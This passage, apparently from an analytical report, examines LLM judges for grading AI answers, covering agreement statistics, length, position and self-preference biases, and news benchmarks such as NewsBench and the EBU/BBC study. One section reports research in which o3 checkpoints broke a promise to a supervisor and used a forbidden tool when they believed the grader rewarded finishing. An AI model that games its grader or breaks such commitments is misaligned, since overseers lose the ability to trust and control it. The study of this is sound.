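Changing the judge from GPT-4.1 to Gemma-4-31B lowered the model's Consensus score by 6.4 points but raised its score on the full benchmark by 6.9 and on Hard by 11.6. Gemma-4-31B is apparently stricter than GPT-4.1 on general criteria and more lenient on specific ones. The physicians' verdicts can't show which judge is right on the specific criteria.

OpenAI and the *MeditronFO* team generated their answers separately, so differences between the answers may account for a little of the change. Gemma and Qwen graded the same answers, so the answers can't explain the difference between the last two rows. Qwen scored them 9.4 points higher on the full benchmark and 15.8 points higher on Hard. Comparing a new model's score with a published one is therefore safe only if the same judge produced both.

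*MeditronFO* also tested judges on a different task, choosing the better of two answers to a clinical case. Clinicians had compared 1,325 pairs of answers, but all the reviewers of a pair agreed on only 576. On those pairs, Gemma-4-31B's kappa was about .59. For all 1,325 pairs, the researchers left out one reviewer per pair and compared both the judge and that reviewer with the most common verdict among the rest. The judge's kappa was .36, slightly above the clinician's .31. Reporting only the unanimous pairs would have made the judge look far more reliable.

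GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger model, agreed with the clinicians on 65.5% of the unanimous pairs, compared with 76.4% for Gemma and at least 66% for the other open models. Judge models therefore need to be tested against experts, since the model that writes the best answers may not be the best at grading them.

### Figures from law

The legal benchmarks in the table report agreement in different ways. The figures for GradeLegal, a study of German exam scripts, are quadratic weighted kappas, and the rest are ordinary kappas.

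| Benchmark | What the judge decided | Judge | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Research Bench | Whether an answer met a criterion | .715 | .644 |
| Legal Research Bench | Whether an answer met every criterion | .710 | .735 |
| LexRubric | Whether an answer met a criterion | .589 | Not reported |
| GradeLegal, public law | Grade from 0 to 18 | .91 | .91 |
| GradeLegal, criminal law | Grade from 0 to 18 | .60 | Not reported |

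In *Legal Research Bench*, the judge seems better than the attorneys at grading individual criteria and slightly worse at grading whole answers. On whole answers, the judge's raw agreement was 86.7% and the attorneys' was 87.9%, a difference of about half an answer out of 45.

*LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal consultations and exam questions, compared the judge with each of three experts separately and averaged the results. This avoids the advantage a judge gets from being compared with the experts' majority. The judge matched the experts on 79.4% of criteria, but without a figure for the experts' agreement with one another, readers can't tell whether the judge's agreement score of .589 is good. Nagl reports a Kendall's tau of .80 for the ranking of systems, which means the judge and the experts put about 90% of the pairs of systems in the same order.

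The public-law result in *GradeLegal* (2026) is the most impressive in the table, because the judge matched the instructor's grades as closely as the human assistants did. But it seems to rest on only 16 scripts from a mock exam. The judge also had a sample solution and the grading scheme. Without them, its agreement fell from .91 to .58 in public law and from .60 to .31 in criminal law. The same materials lowered GPT-5.1's agreement, so a designer can't assume they will help every judge.

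Another benchmark of German case solutions, *BenGER* (2026), reports several statistics because each can miss a different fault. The judge's grades correlated at .76 with the average of three human reviewers' grades. When the researchers reduced the grades to pass or fail, kappa was .60. According to Nagl, the judge disagreed with the reviewers most about presentation and about results reached in a different way from the reference solution.

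### Raw agreement and kappa across 21 judges

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, June 2026) compared 21 judge models from nine providers, using about 541,000 judgements. One of the tests was MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons in which human experts had chosen the better of two chatbot answers or called a tie. Every judge's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was between 33.8 and 41.3 points below its raw agreement with the experts. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with raw agreement of 84.9% and a kappa of .51.

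Raw agreement was 84.9%, but kappa was .51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one-third because there are three possible verdicts. That rate is too low to explain the gap, since it would give a kappa of (.849 − .333) / (1 − .333), or about .77. Chance agreement would have to be about 69% to bring kappa down to .51.

Ties probably explain much of the rest. The raw figure leaves out comparisons that the human experts called a tie, while kappa seems to include them, so the two statistics cover different sets of comparisons. The average gap was also much smaller on the other two tests. It was 23.7 points on JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers, and 10.2 on RewardBench, which uses pairs with a known better answer. The study is good evidence that raw agreement can overstate how good a judge is, but subtracting 35 to 40 points is not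 a general correction.

The judges' ranking also changed between tests. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. The 21 judges' kappas ranged from .38 to .51 on MT-Bench, compared with .27 to .88 on JudgeBench, so small differences in kappa on MT-Bench moved judges several places. Designers of a news benchmark would therefore learn little about their judge from its rank on a general test.

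Consistency is not enough either, because a judge can make the same mistakes every time. Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts when Norman and colleagues repeated the MT-Bench comparisons (.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency), but its kappa on JudgeBench was only .29.

Kappa can make agreement look too low when nearly all verdicts are the same. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of summaries of court rulings, two sets of ratings for the form of the summaries matched exactly in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than one point. Kappa was still −.11, worse than chance, because one rating was so common that chance agreement was about as high as actual agreement. Publishing the full table of verdicts (both flagged, both passed, only the judge flagged, only the experts flagged) lets readers see whether kappa is low because the judge and experts often disagree or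 because one verdict is very common.

### What Forum AI's 86% can mean

According to Forum AI, about 30% of the chatbots' answers contained at least one factual error. The company has not published the full table of verdicts, so what its judges' 86% agreement with the experts implies about the 30% depends on some assumptions:

- The 86% applies to factual accuracy alone. Forum AI's judges also grade neutrality and source quality, and the company gives no separate figures. An average of 86% could come from 96% on sources, 82% on accuracy and 80% on neutrality.
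- The judges and experts gave each answer a yes-or-no verdict on whether it contained an error.
- The answers used to measure agreement resemble those in the benchmark, and the judges agree with experts equally often on both.

Kappa depends on how many answers the judge model and the experts flag as wrong. If each flags a share $p$ of the answers, they agree by chance in $p^2 + (1-p)^2$ of cases.

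| Share flagged by each side | Agreement by chance | Kappa if raw agreement is 86% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | .72 |
| 30% | 58% | .67 |
| 10% | 82% | .22 |

At 30%, the judge would be fairly good. At 10%, a judge that never flagged anything would have higher raw agreement, 90%.

The 86% agreement also leaves a wide range for the share of answers in which the experts find an error. The judge and the experts disagree on 14% of answers, and each disagreement is either a false alarm, where only the judge flags an error, or a miss, where only the experts do. The judge flags 30% of answers, so the experts would flag 16% if every disagreement were a false alarm and 44% if every one were a miss. If false alarms and misses are equally common, the experts and the judge flag the same share.

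The true figure is unlikely to be at either extreme, but nothing Forum AI has published shows where in the range it lies. Comparisons between chatbots are more reliable when the gap is large. The judges flagged 9% of ChatGPT's answers and 41% of Claude's. If the 86% agreement rate held for each chatbot separately, the experts would flag 5 to 23% of ChatGPT's answers and 27 to 55% of Claude's, so ChatGPT would still be more accurate. The lower limit for ChatGPT is 5% because the judges and experts would disagree on 14% of its answers. At most 9 of those 14 points can be false alarms, since the judges flagged only 9% of the answers, so at least 5 must be errors the judges missed.

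### Correcting for the judge's errors

Testers can replace this range with an estimate if they know how often the judge misses errors and how often it raises false alarms. Agnoli and colleagues corrected HallOumi's verdicts on Google's citations in this way. In general, if the judge flags a share $q$ of all answers, a share $h$ of those that experts would flag and a share $f$ of those that experts would pass, then the share that experts would flag is

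$$\pi = \frac{q-f}{h-f}$$

Two judges can need very different corrections even when their overall figures are the same, for example when each flags 30% of the answers and agrees with the experts on 86% of them.

| Judge | Errors it catches ($h$) | Sound answers it flags ($f$) | Experts' rate ($\pi$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 90% | 15% | 20% |
| Cautious | 72% | 6% | 36% |

To estimate $h$ and $f$, testers need new expert verdicts on a random sample of the benchmark's answers. The sample has to include answers that the judge passed, because experts who check only flagged answers will find the false alarms but none of the misses. To save time, testers can include extra flagged answers, provided they give flagged answers less weight in the calculation.

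The sample also has to contain enough errors. If experts grade 300 answers and find errors in 30% of them, testers have 90 flawed answers from which to estimate $h$. An estimate of 75% would then have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way. If only 10% are flawed, testers have 30 flawed answers and the margin grows to about 15 points. Dividing by $h-f$ makes the final estimate even more uncertain, especially if the judge can barely tell sound answers from flawed ones.

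Choosing a judge with balanced errors doesn't remove the need for this correction. Drozdov and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 over Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 partly because its two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. It passed 66.3% of the criteria, compared with 67.7% for the attorneys' majority. But it passed about 90% of the criteria that the attorneys considered met and 17% of those they considered unmet. The same error rates would make strong and weak models look more alike than they are. A model that met 90% of the criteria would score about 82%, and one that met 40% would score about 46%.

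A judge's error rates may vary from one chatbot or subject to another. A judge might catch 90% of wrong election dates but only half of misattributed quotations, and chatbots differ in which of these mistakes they make. *MeditronFO* concluded that no single constant could convert Gemma's HealthBench scores into GPT-4.1's, because the difference changed with the type of criterion. For a news benchmark, experts would ideally grade a separate sample for each chatbot, with enough answers on each major subject to show whether the judge's error rates differ.

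## Errors that judge models make

A judge model's random errors largely cancel out over thousands of answers, but an error that favours one kind of answer can change which chatbot ranks first. Researchers have found several such errors, and their size depends heavily on what the judge has to decide.

### Longer answers

A judge model can mistake length for quality, for example by preferring a 600-word answer about warfarin to a 200-word one with the same advice. Nagl lists this preference for long answers among the known faults of judge models. Some of the extra credit may be deserved, because a longer answer may contain more of the facts the rubric asks for. Human graders also give higher grades to answers that are longer, more legibly handwritten or contain legal jargon. Calibrating a judge on experts' grades could therefore pass on the experts' preference for length.

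*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) found that length had very little effect. The benchmark, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, has 80 tasks that professionals in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting might give a junior colleague. Each task has roughly 15 to 60 yes-or-no criteria. GPT-5 has a setting that controls how much it writes, so the researchers could change the length of its reports without changing the model.

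| GPT-5's length setting | Average length in characters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3,732 | 62.2% |
| Medium | 5,388 | 65.2% |
| High | 7,133 | 66.3% |

Moving from medium to high made the reports 32% longer but raised the score by only 1.1 points, which is within the normal variation between runs. Some of that gain may be deserved, because longer reports can meet more criteria. GPT-5-nano wrote more than twice as much as o3, an older OpenAI model, but scored 50.1% compared with o3's 61.4%.

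Length seemed to matter much more in *JUDGMENTBENCH* than in *ProfBench*. In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, it was associated with about two-thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better document. Those graders were people choosing between whole documents, whereas a judge model in *ProfBench* decides whether a report makes a particular point, and padding doesn't help a report do that.

Narrow criteria seem to be the best protection against judges' bias toward longer answers. Human-written criteria greatly improved judges' choices in Zhang and colleagues' difficult pairs of answers, where the worse answer was often longer, though length was only one of the things that had misled the judges. Designers can also adjust scores for length, as HealthBench Professional does. To measure the bias directly, they could pad some answers without adding facts and check whether the judge's scores rise.

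### The first answer or the second

When a judge model compares two answers, their order can affect its verdict. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the biases that earlier research has found, but doesn't measure it.

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers from chatbots A and B. A is clearly better in 35 pairs and B in another 35. The other 30 are too close to call, and for those the judge always picks the answer that comes first. If the designer always puts A first, A wins 65 to 35, although the two chatbots are equally good.

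The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and record a tie if the verdict changes. This doubles the number of judgments. In the example, it would give each chatbot 35 wins, with 30 ties. Choosing the order at random requires only one judgment per comparison and would give each chatbot about 50 wins on average, but it doesn't show how many of those wins depended on position.

Position bias, a judge model's tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears in the order, will probably be largest when the answers are close in quality, so a rate measured on one set of chatbots may not apply to another. Designers can measure the bias on their own answers by counting how often reversing the order changes the verdict. The problem doesn't arise when a judge grades one answer at a time against a rubric.

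### The judge's own answers

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, describe self-preference as a judge scoring its own text above other text that people consider equally good. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) discusses the possible role of familiarity, since a model's own text is more familiar to it. Shared mistakes could be another cause, because a model that gives a wrong date in an answer will probably mark that date as correct when it grades the answer.

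A strong model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) addresses this by using questions with known correct answers. According to *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, earlier studies found that judges still favoured their own verdicts, and those of related models, after controlling for quality.

Wang and colleagues measured the bias by comparing judge models' verdicts with those of human professionals, who had marked every criterion as met or not met in reports by o3, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 4. The table shows the percentage of criteria each judge marked as met minus the professionals' percentage, so a positive figure means that the judge was more generous.

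| Judge | o3's reports | DeepSeek R1's reports | Grok 4's reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, high reasoning effort | +2.0 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | −11.6 | −9.3 | −8.8 |
| Grok 4 | +0.7 | +2.5 | +1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | +5.5 | +4.6 | +5.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | −14.5 | −2.1 | −0.7 |

The first three judges graded their own reports along with two others. Each graded its own more leniently than the average of the other two, by about 1.4 points for o3, 0.9 for DeepSeek R1 and 0.2 for Grok 4. Differences this small matter only when two models have nearly the same score. The largest bias in the table came from GPT-4.1-nano, an OpenAI model, which marked OpenAI's own o3 down by 14.5 points but Grok 4 by only 0.7.

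Wang and colleagues summarise each judge's bias as the gap between its highest and lowest errors in scoring the models. GPT-4.1 scored all three models about 5 points too high, so its gap is only 0.9 points and it barely changed their order. The gap for GPT-4.1-nano is 13.8 points.

To address this, Wang and colleagues chose a judge with a small gap. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had a gap of 3.0 with long reasoning and 0.6 with short reasoning. Using long reasoning only for physics, chemistry and questions of style reduced the gap to 0.5, with a macro-F1 of .787. They seem to have chosen this combination using the same verdicts they used to measure its performance, so the gap may be larger on new reports.

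Other research suggests that self-preference can be a bigger problem. In a large experiment on hiring, language models consistently preferred résumés they had written to those by people or other models, even when the researchers controlled for content quality. The bias was particularly large against human-written résumés. These results may be compatible with the small biases in *ProfBench*, which contains no reports by people and so can't show whether judges favour AI writing over human writing. Its yes-or-no criteria also leave less room for preference than a choice between two pieces of work.

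Hiding authors' names may not do much to stop judge models from favoring their own work. In *The Quiet Bundling*, two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, graded 25 pieces of code with randomly assigned author labels. Claude graded code about equally whether the label said Claude or Codex. Codex slightly preferred code labeled as its own to code labeled as Claude's, but both agents gave the highest grades to code labeled as written by a person. The experiment tested how the agents reacted to names, but a judge that sees no name could still prefer familiar text.

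A safer approach is to use a judge from a company whose models aren't in the test, or to compare results from judges made by several companies. Designers also need to check where the criteria came from. Wang and colleagues criticise another benchmark, DeepResearch Bench, because Gemini 2.5 Pro generated both its criteria and its reference answers. The model then scored more than 48.5 out of 50 on each of the four qualities tested. As with GAMUT, changing the judge wouldn't remove an advantage that comes from the criteria.

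### Polished answers with serious errors

Text inside an answer can sway a judge model for reasons unrelated to the answer's quality. A professional style may have had this effect in Karp and colleagues' experiment with the Polish legal exam that selects members of the National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates draft a judgment from the facts of a case and need at least 50 of 100 points to pass.

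GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik 2.6 each wrote a judgment, and the official examining committee graded the judgments. Karp and colleagues then gave the same judgments to GPT-4o, along with the official criteria and the correct legal analysis.

| Author of the judgment | Committee's total | GPT-4o's total | Committee's points for legal provisions (of 30) | GPT-4o's points for legal provisions (of 30) |
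|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The committee failed all three judgments, while GPT-4o gave them 85 to 90 points. The committee found that the models had cited irrelevant or non-existent provisions, and that GPT-4.1 had addressed a legal problem that wasn't in the case. Yet GPT-4o gave all three judgments nearly full marks for their use of the law. Its total scores differed by only 5 points, compared with 29 for the committee's.

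The committee and GPT-4o agreed much more closely on language. The committee scored both GPT-4.1 and Claude at 7 out of 10, and GPT-4o scored them at 8. Committee members said GPT-4.1's judgment looked genuine until they read it carefully. GPT-4o seems to have scored it on how it looked at first.

Self-preference can't explain these scores, because GPT-4o ranked Claude's judgment above the one by GPT-4.1, which is also an OpenAI model. But the experiment involved only three judgments on one case, and GPT-4o is an old model. The criteria were also broad. One offered up to 30 points for using existing, necessary and applicable law, so GPT-4o had to assess many provisions at once and give them a single score.

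Karp and colleagues recommend that people check the judge model's work. A more specific rubric should also help, as it did in the Chinese lottery case, where the experts' criteria exposed gaps in the reasoning behind a correct conclusion. For the Polish exam, experts could write a separate criterion for each provision that a good judgment must apply. A program could catch invented articles by looking up every cited article in the statute book. The judge model would then only have to decide whether the real ones fit the facts.

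### Two defensible readings

The Polish judge gave scores that no expert on the committee would have defended. A judge can also reproduce one reasonable expert view and miss another. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) compared three examiners trained by Thailand's bar council with 26 judge models. All graded the same 15 exam answers, using the same question, model solution and official grading rules.

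The examiners disagreed about three answers to a question on company directors. Each answer reached the right conclusion but omitted the section of the law that decided the case. Under the rules, a correct conclusion earns 0 to 1 points out of 10 if the reasoning is unusable and 7 to 8 if it is good. The rules don't cover sound reasoning that omits a key provision. Examiner A treated the omission as nearly disqualifying, and examiners B and C did not.

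| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Second | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Third | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

The three judges in the table mentioned the missing section every time they explained a score, but they treated the omission more like B and C did.

Of the 26 judges, 16 had an average score on these answers within the majority's range of 6 to 8, and six more were at most a point outside it. Another three fell between the majority and examiner A. No judge applied A's strict reading consistently, and only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to A, with scores of 5.5, 1 and 0.5.

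This makes the judges look more reliable than the examiners. On all 15 answers, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was .77 among the three judges in the table and .36 among the examiners. Without the three disputed answers, the figures are .79 and .73. Most of the judges' apparent advantage therefore comes from leaving out one examiner's defensible view. Adding judges to a panel wouldn't restore that view if they all share the same reading.

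Designers can make the problem worse by choosing the judge that agrees most with the majority of experts, since this would eliminate any judge that graded like A. But this selection can't explain the result in Thailand, because Akarajaradwong and colleagues included models of many sizes from many companies. They also found no sign that stronger models were more likely to grade in line with the minority view. Eight of the judges had been tested on the exam themselves, and none of them graded like A, regardless of their scores.

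The evidence comes from three answers to one question, with a single examiner in the minority, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere. If it did, it would be a serious problem for a news benchmark. Suppose most of a panel would pass an answer that omits the ceasefire monitors' findings, but a former diplomat would fail it for that omission. A judge that follows the majority would pass the answer, and the score wouldn't reflect the diplomat's objection.

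Clearer grading rules should help. The examiners agreed with one another as closely as the three judges did on the ten answers to the other two questions, where the rules left less in doubt. This is only indirect evidence, because the questions also differed in other ways. A designer could show the experts some disputed answers, ask whether the omission should make an answer fail, and write their decision into the rubric. If the experts still disagree, the benchmark could report a separate score for each interpretation.

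Two of the smaller judges made simpler mistakes. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave every answer either 3.5 or 7.5, so it couldn't distinguish an average answer from a fairly good one. GPT-5.4 Mini gave the disputed answers 7.5 or 8 because their conclusions were correct, although it described their reasoning as wrong or incomplete in its comments. Designers can catch the first mistake by checking which scores a judge uses, and the second by comparing its scores with its comments.

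### When a score becomes a training reward

Developers can also use a judge's scores as rewards for training other models. Over many rounds, a model trained this way learns to write whatever the judge scores highly, including answers that the judge overrates. If a judge gives extra points for length, the model will learn to write longer answers. A judge as lenient as GPT-4o was in Poland would reward invented law written in a convincing legal style.

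AI companies can already buy expert standards for training. Forum AI offers training data as well as evaluations, according to Axios. Wang and colleagues also see expert rubrics as a way to extend reward-based training to professional work that has no single correct answer.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied how such training can change a model. It tested for reward-seeking, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Such a model is hard to recognise because it behaves like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

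The researchers therefore made what the grader rewards conflict with what the developer wants. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run, before any safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other on documents stating the opposite. They used documents because a model might not treat a statement in its instructions as true, or might recognise it as a test.

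Each copy then promised a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool and received a coding task that it could complete only with that tool. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

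The later version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. Harmless choices of coding style showed a similar trend. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions favored the grader's preferences over those of users or developers more than earlier versions did. The models' preferences changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader, so they hadn't simply become more obedient to everyone.

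Training a model to cheat on tests can make it shift further towards the grader's preferred coding style. The average shift was 86 percentage points in a version of gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to cheat, up from 33 in the original model. In a companion article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) report a much smaller change in a Kimi K2.5 model that had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

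These experiments don't show how the released version of o3 behaves, because the versions tested had no safety training. They also didn't test models trained on expert rubrics. But the same thing could happen with a judge for news answers. If the judge usually rewards quoting both governments, a model might learn to quote both even when investigators have shown that one government's account is false. This would raise the model's score while making some of its answers more misleading.

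Training on a wider range of questions may not stop a model from learning to satisfy the judge instead of improving its answers, because a model that correctly predicts what the judge rewards can still earn high rewards on all of them. Fixing the judge's known errors would keep training from rewarding some bad answers. Developers should also use a different judge for the final test, since a model that has learned what one judge rewards will score well with that judge whether or not its answers have improved. Throughout training, experts who didn't help build the judge can grade a sample of new answers. If the judge's scores keep rising but the experts' don't, the model is probably learning to raise its scores without giving better answers.

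## What expert-designed tests of AI news answers have found

Four recent tests of AI answers about the news produced very different results. Forum AI announced in May 2026 that 90% of chatbots' answers about the American midterm elections were flawed. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), which represents public broadcasters, and the BBC reported significant problems in 45% of answers in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The American broadcaster NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard found that chatbots rejected false claims about three-quarters of the time, as NPR reported in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact reported accurate answers to many questions but several recurring faults.

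| | NewsBench | EBU and BBC | Full Fact | NPR and NewsGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the questions | Forum AI, drawing on questions people ask online | The project team, from questions that audiences had asked | Full Fact | NPR and NewsGuard, from 15 false claims |
| Size | 3,136 prompts, four chatbots | 30 core questions, four chatbots, 22 broadcasters | 22 questions, five chatbots, repeated over ten weeks | 30 questions, six chatbots |
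| Who graded | Judge models calibrated on experts' verdicts | Journalists at the broadcasters | Full Fact's staff, by hand | NPR, using NewsGuard's fact checks |
| What counted as failure | A factual error, a partisan lean or a poor source | Anything that could materially mislead a user | Faults on any of five criteria | Anything short of clearly rejecting the false claim |
| What the testers published | Summary results and examples, with a white paper on methods | Methods, results and many graded examples | Questions, benchmark answers and full analysis | Grading rules, results and some of the questions |

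### NewsBench's results

Forum AI gave its 3,136 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok and collected 12,542 answers. The prompts covered politics, foreign affairs, the economy, healthcare, education and everyday consumer questions. Forum AI used judge models to check the answers for factual accuracy, neutrality and source quality, and found at least one verifiable factual error in about 30% of them. The rate varied widely between chatbots.

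| Chatbot | Answers with a factual error | Direction of neutrality failures | Foreign-policy answers citing state-controlled media | Answers citing a commercial source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 9% | 16 left for each 1 right | 51% | 56% |
| Gemini | 25% | 5 left for each 1 right | Not given | Not given |
| Claude | 41% | 13 left for each 1 right | Not given | Not given |
| Grok | 43% | 4 right for each 1 left | 44% | 74% |

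Some of the errors were serious. Gemini's answer about health insurance in Arkansas gave a premium increase of 65 to 67%, when the approved average was about 22%. Claude attributed two quotations about campaign strategy to Raul Grijalva, a congressman who had died months earlier. Other errors were small, such as a stock price off by a few dollars or a market date off by one day.

In *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*, the online newspaper Statement also reported error rates of 44% on breaking news and 26% on "evergreen" questions, which don't depend on recent events. Among prompts relevant to voters, the error rate was 45% on Iran and war powers but 27% on the economy, prices and tariffs. If every prompt was either breaking or evergreen, an overall error rate of 30% means about a fifth of the prompts concerned breaking news.

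Forum AI also calls finance and markets a particular weak spot, with error rates of 43% for Claude and 37% for Grok. But Claude's rate across all topics was 41% and Grok's was 43%, so Claude did only slightly worse on finance than usual and Grok did better.

Almost a quarter of all answers failed the neutrality check. Forum AI tested one form of bias with two opposite prompts, "voter ID laws protect democracy" and "voter ID laws threaten democracy". ChatGPT endorsed whichever view the prompt expressed, while Grok took the right-wing position both times. Claude and Gemini passed by discussing each claim without endorsing it.

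The ratios in the table cover only answers that leaned left or right. They don't show how often each chatbot failed, so a chatbot with a ratio of 16 to 1 could still be more neutral overall than one with 4 to 1. Forum AI writes that the pattern "hardened" on election prompts, but this is true of only two chatbots. Among the answers that leaned, the share leaning left rose from about 93% to 100% for Claude and from about 83% to 90% for Gemini. ChatGPT's share fell slightly, from about 94% to 92%, and the share of Grok's that leaned right fell from about 80% to 76%.

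About 15% of all answers, and 35% of those on foreign policy, cited at least one state-controlled foreign outlet. If the four chatbots answered equal numbers of foreign-policy prompts, Claude and Gemini must have cited such outlets in an average of about 22% of their foreign-policy answers. Some of these citations had little to do with the question. For example, Claude cited Global Times, a Chinese state tabloid, in an answer about what form of government the United States has. Over 45% of answers cited a commercial source such as a shop, bank or consulting firm. Claude and Grok cited Ammo.com, an online firearm retailer, on a question about liberals' views of gun regulation.

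Of the four chatbots tested, Claude had the highest average score for source quality, but its rate of factual errors was more than four times ChatGPT's. According to The Star, Forum AI considers one of the study's "sharpest findings" to be that the answers with the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain buried errors. Comparing the four chatbots can't establish that pattern, because Claude and ChatGPT differ in many ways besides source quality. Forum AI would need to show that well-sourced answers contain more errors than poorly sourced ones from the same chatbot.

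### What the 90% figure counts

According to its announcement, Forum AI counts an election answer as flawed if it gets a fact wrong, clearly favours one political side or cites a news outlet that a foreign government controls. The Star reports that nearly 36% of election answers contained a factual error. Another 54% or so therefore counted as flawed even though the judges found no factual error in them.

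The overall failure rates are too low to explain the 90% figure for election answers. Across all topics, just under 25% of answers failed on neutrality and about 15% cited state-controlled media, so at most 40% had either fault. Either the election answers did much worse than average on these two checks, or the 90% also includes other sourcing faults. Forum AI's statement to the press supports the second explanation, since it refers to failures of "source selection" in general. Citations of commercial sources could account for much of the difference, but Forum AI accepts that citing one is not automatically a problem.

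A combined figure also accumulates the judges' false alarms. If the judges wrongly flagged 10% of sound answers on each of the three checks, and these mistakes were independent, about 27% of flawless answers (1 − 0.9³) would count as flawed. Forum AI's announcement doesn't give the judges' false-alarm rate, so readers can't correct the 90% figure for it.

Readers can easily mistake the 90% for an error rate. One of Forum AI's own experts published it in the newsletter Anchor Change, in *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, whose headline continued "The tools are wrong 90% of the time." The 36% is much closer to what most people would understand by "wrong", and it is worrying for voters even without the other two checks.

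Forum AI could answer most of these questions by publishing the three failure rates for election answers separately, and the overlap between them. The announcement also omits the number of election prompts, the length of the answers and the share of errors that were serious. Some of these details may be in the white paper.

Anthropic asked to see the data and told Bloomberg that it trains Claude to be politically even-handed and to treat opposing views with equal depth. OpenAI, Google and xAI did not comment. Statement also asked the four chatbots, which produced more than 4,000 words, but their output does not count as a response from the companies. ChatGPT's output included the reasonable objection that NewsBench measures how closely an answer resembles professional journalism, not how close it is to the truth. The objection applies to the checks on neutrality and sources, but hardly to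 a quotation from the wrong politician.

### Journalists as graders

The EBU and BBC used people to grade every answer. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 core questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. They collected the answers in May and June 2025 and graded 2,709 of them on five criteria:

- accuracy, including the accuracy of quotations
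- whether the cited sources support the claims
- whether the answer separates opinion from fact
- whether it adds a slant that its source doesn't have
- whether it gives enough context for a reader who isn't an expert

For each criterion, the journalists could report no issues, some issues or significant issues, or say they didn't know. The EBU and BBC's companion *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) defines a significant issue as one that could materially mislead the user. 45% of answers had a significant issue on at least one criterion. Including lesser issues raises the figure to 81%, so the testers could have published a headline figure almost as alarming as Forum AI's.

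Sourcing was the most common significant problem, affecting 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20% and context at 14%. Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. The average for the other three was about 34%. Most of Gemini's problems involved sources. In one answer, it attributed a claim to Radio France, based on a segment that was satire, but linked to a video from the British newspaper The Telegraph.

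The wording of the questions probably made the chatbots' sourcing worse. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, such as "Use DW sources where possible" for Germany's Deutsche Welle. When Georgia's public broadcaster asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing about it on the broadcaster's site and concluded that, according to the site, Musk had not made one. A user who hadn't requested that site would be unlikely to get this mistake. The request suited the broadcasters, who wanted to know how chatbots treat their journalism, but few people phrase questions that way.

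The broadcasters also have an interest in the results. They fear losing visitors to chatbots, and their report calls for publishers to have more control over how AI companies use their work. The grades could still be accurate, and a news organisation's own journalists are well placed to notice when a chatbot distorts its reporting. After an earlier BBC study, The Decoder suggested that independent reviewers and a comparison with human mistakes would make such research more useful. Without that comparison, it's hard to tell how much worse a 20% rate of serious inaccuracy is than the rate for journalists answering the same questions quickly.

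In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% between the two studies. The chatbots' refusal rate also fell, from 3% in the first BBC study to 0.5% in the international one (17 of 3,113 questions, including those that individual broadcasters added). The EBU and BBC didn't grade refusals, so a refusal couldn't count as a misleading answer.

### The same questions every day

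Full Fact's staff asked the chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and compared repeated answers to 22 of them with benchmark answers that Full Fact had written. The Turkish broadcaster's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* names the five chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Full Fact scores answers on five criteria:

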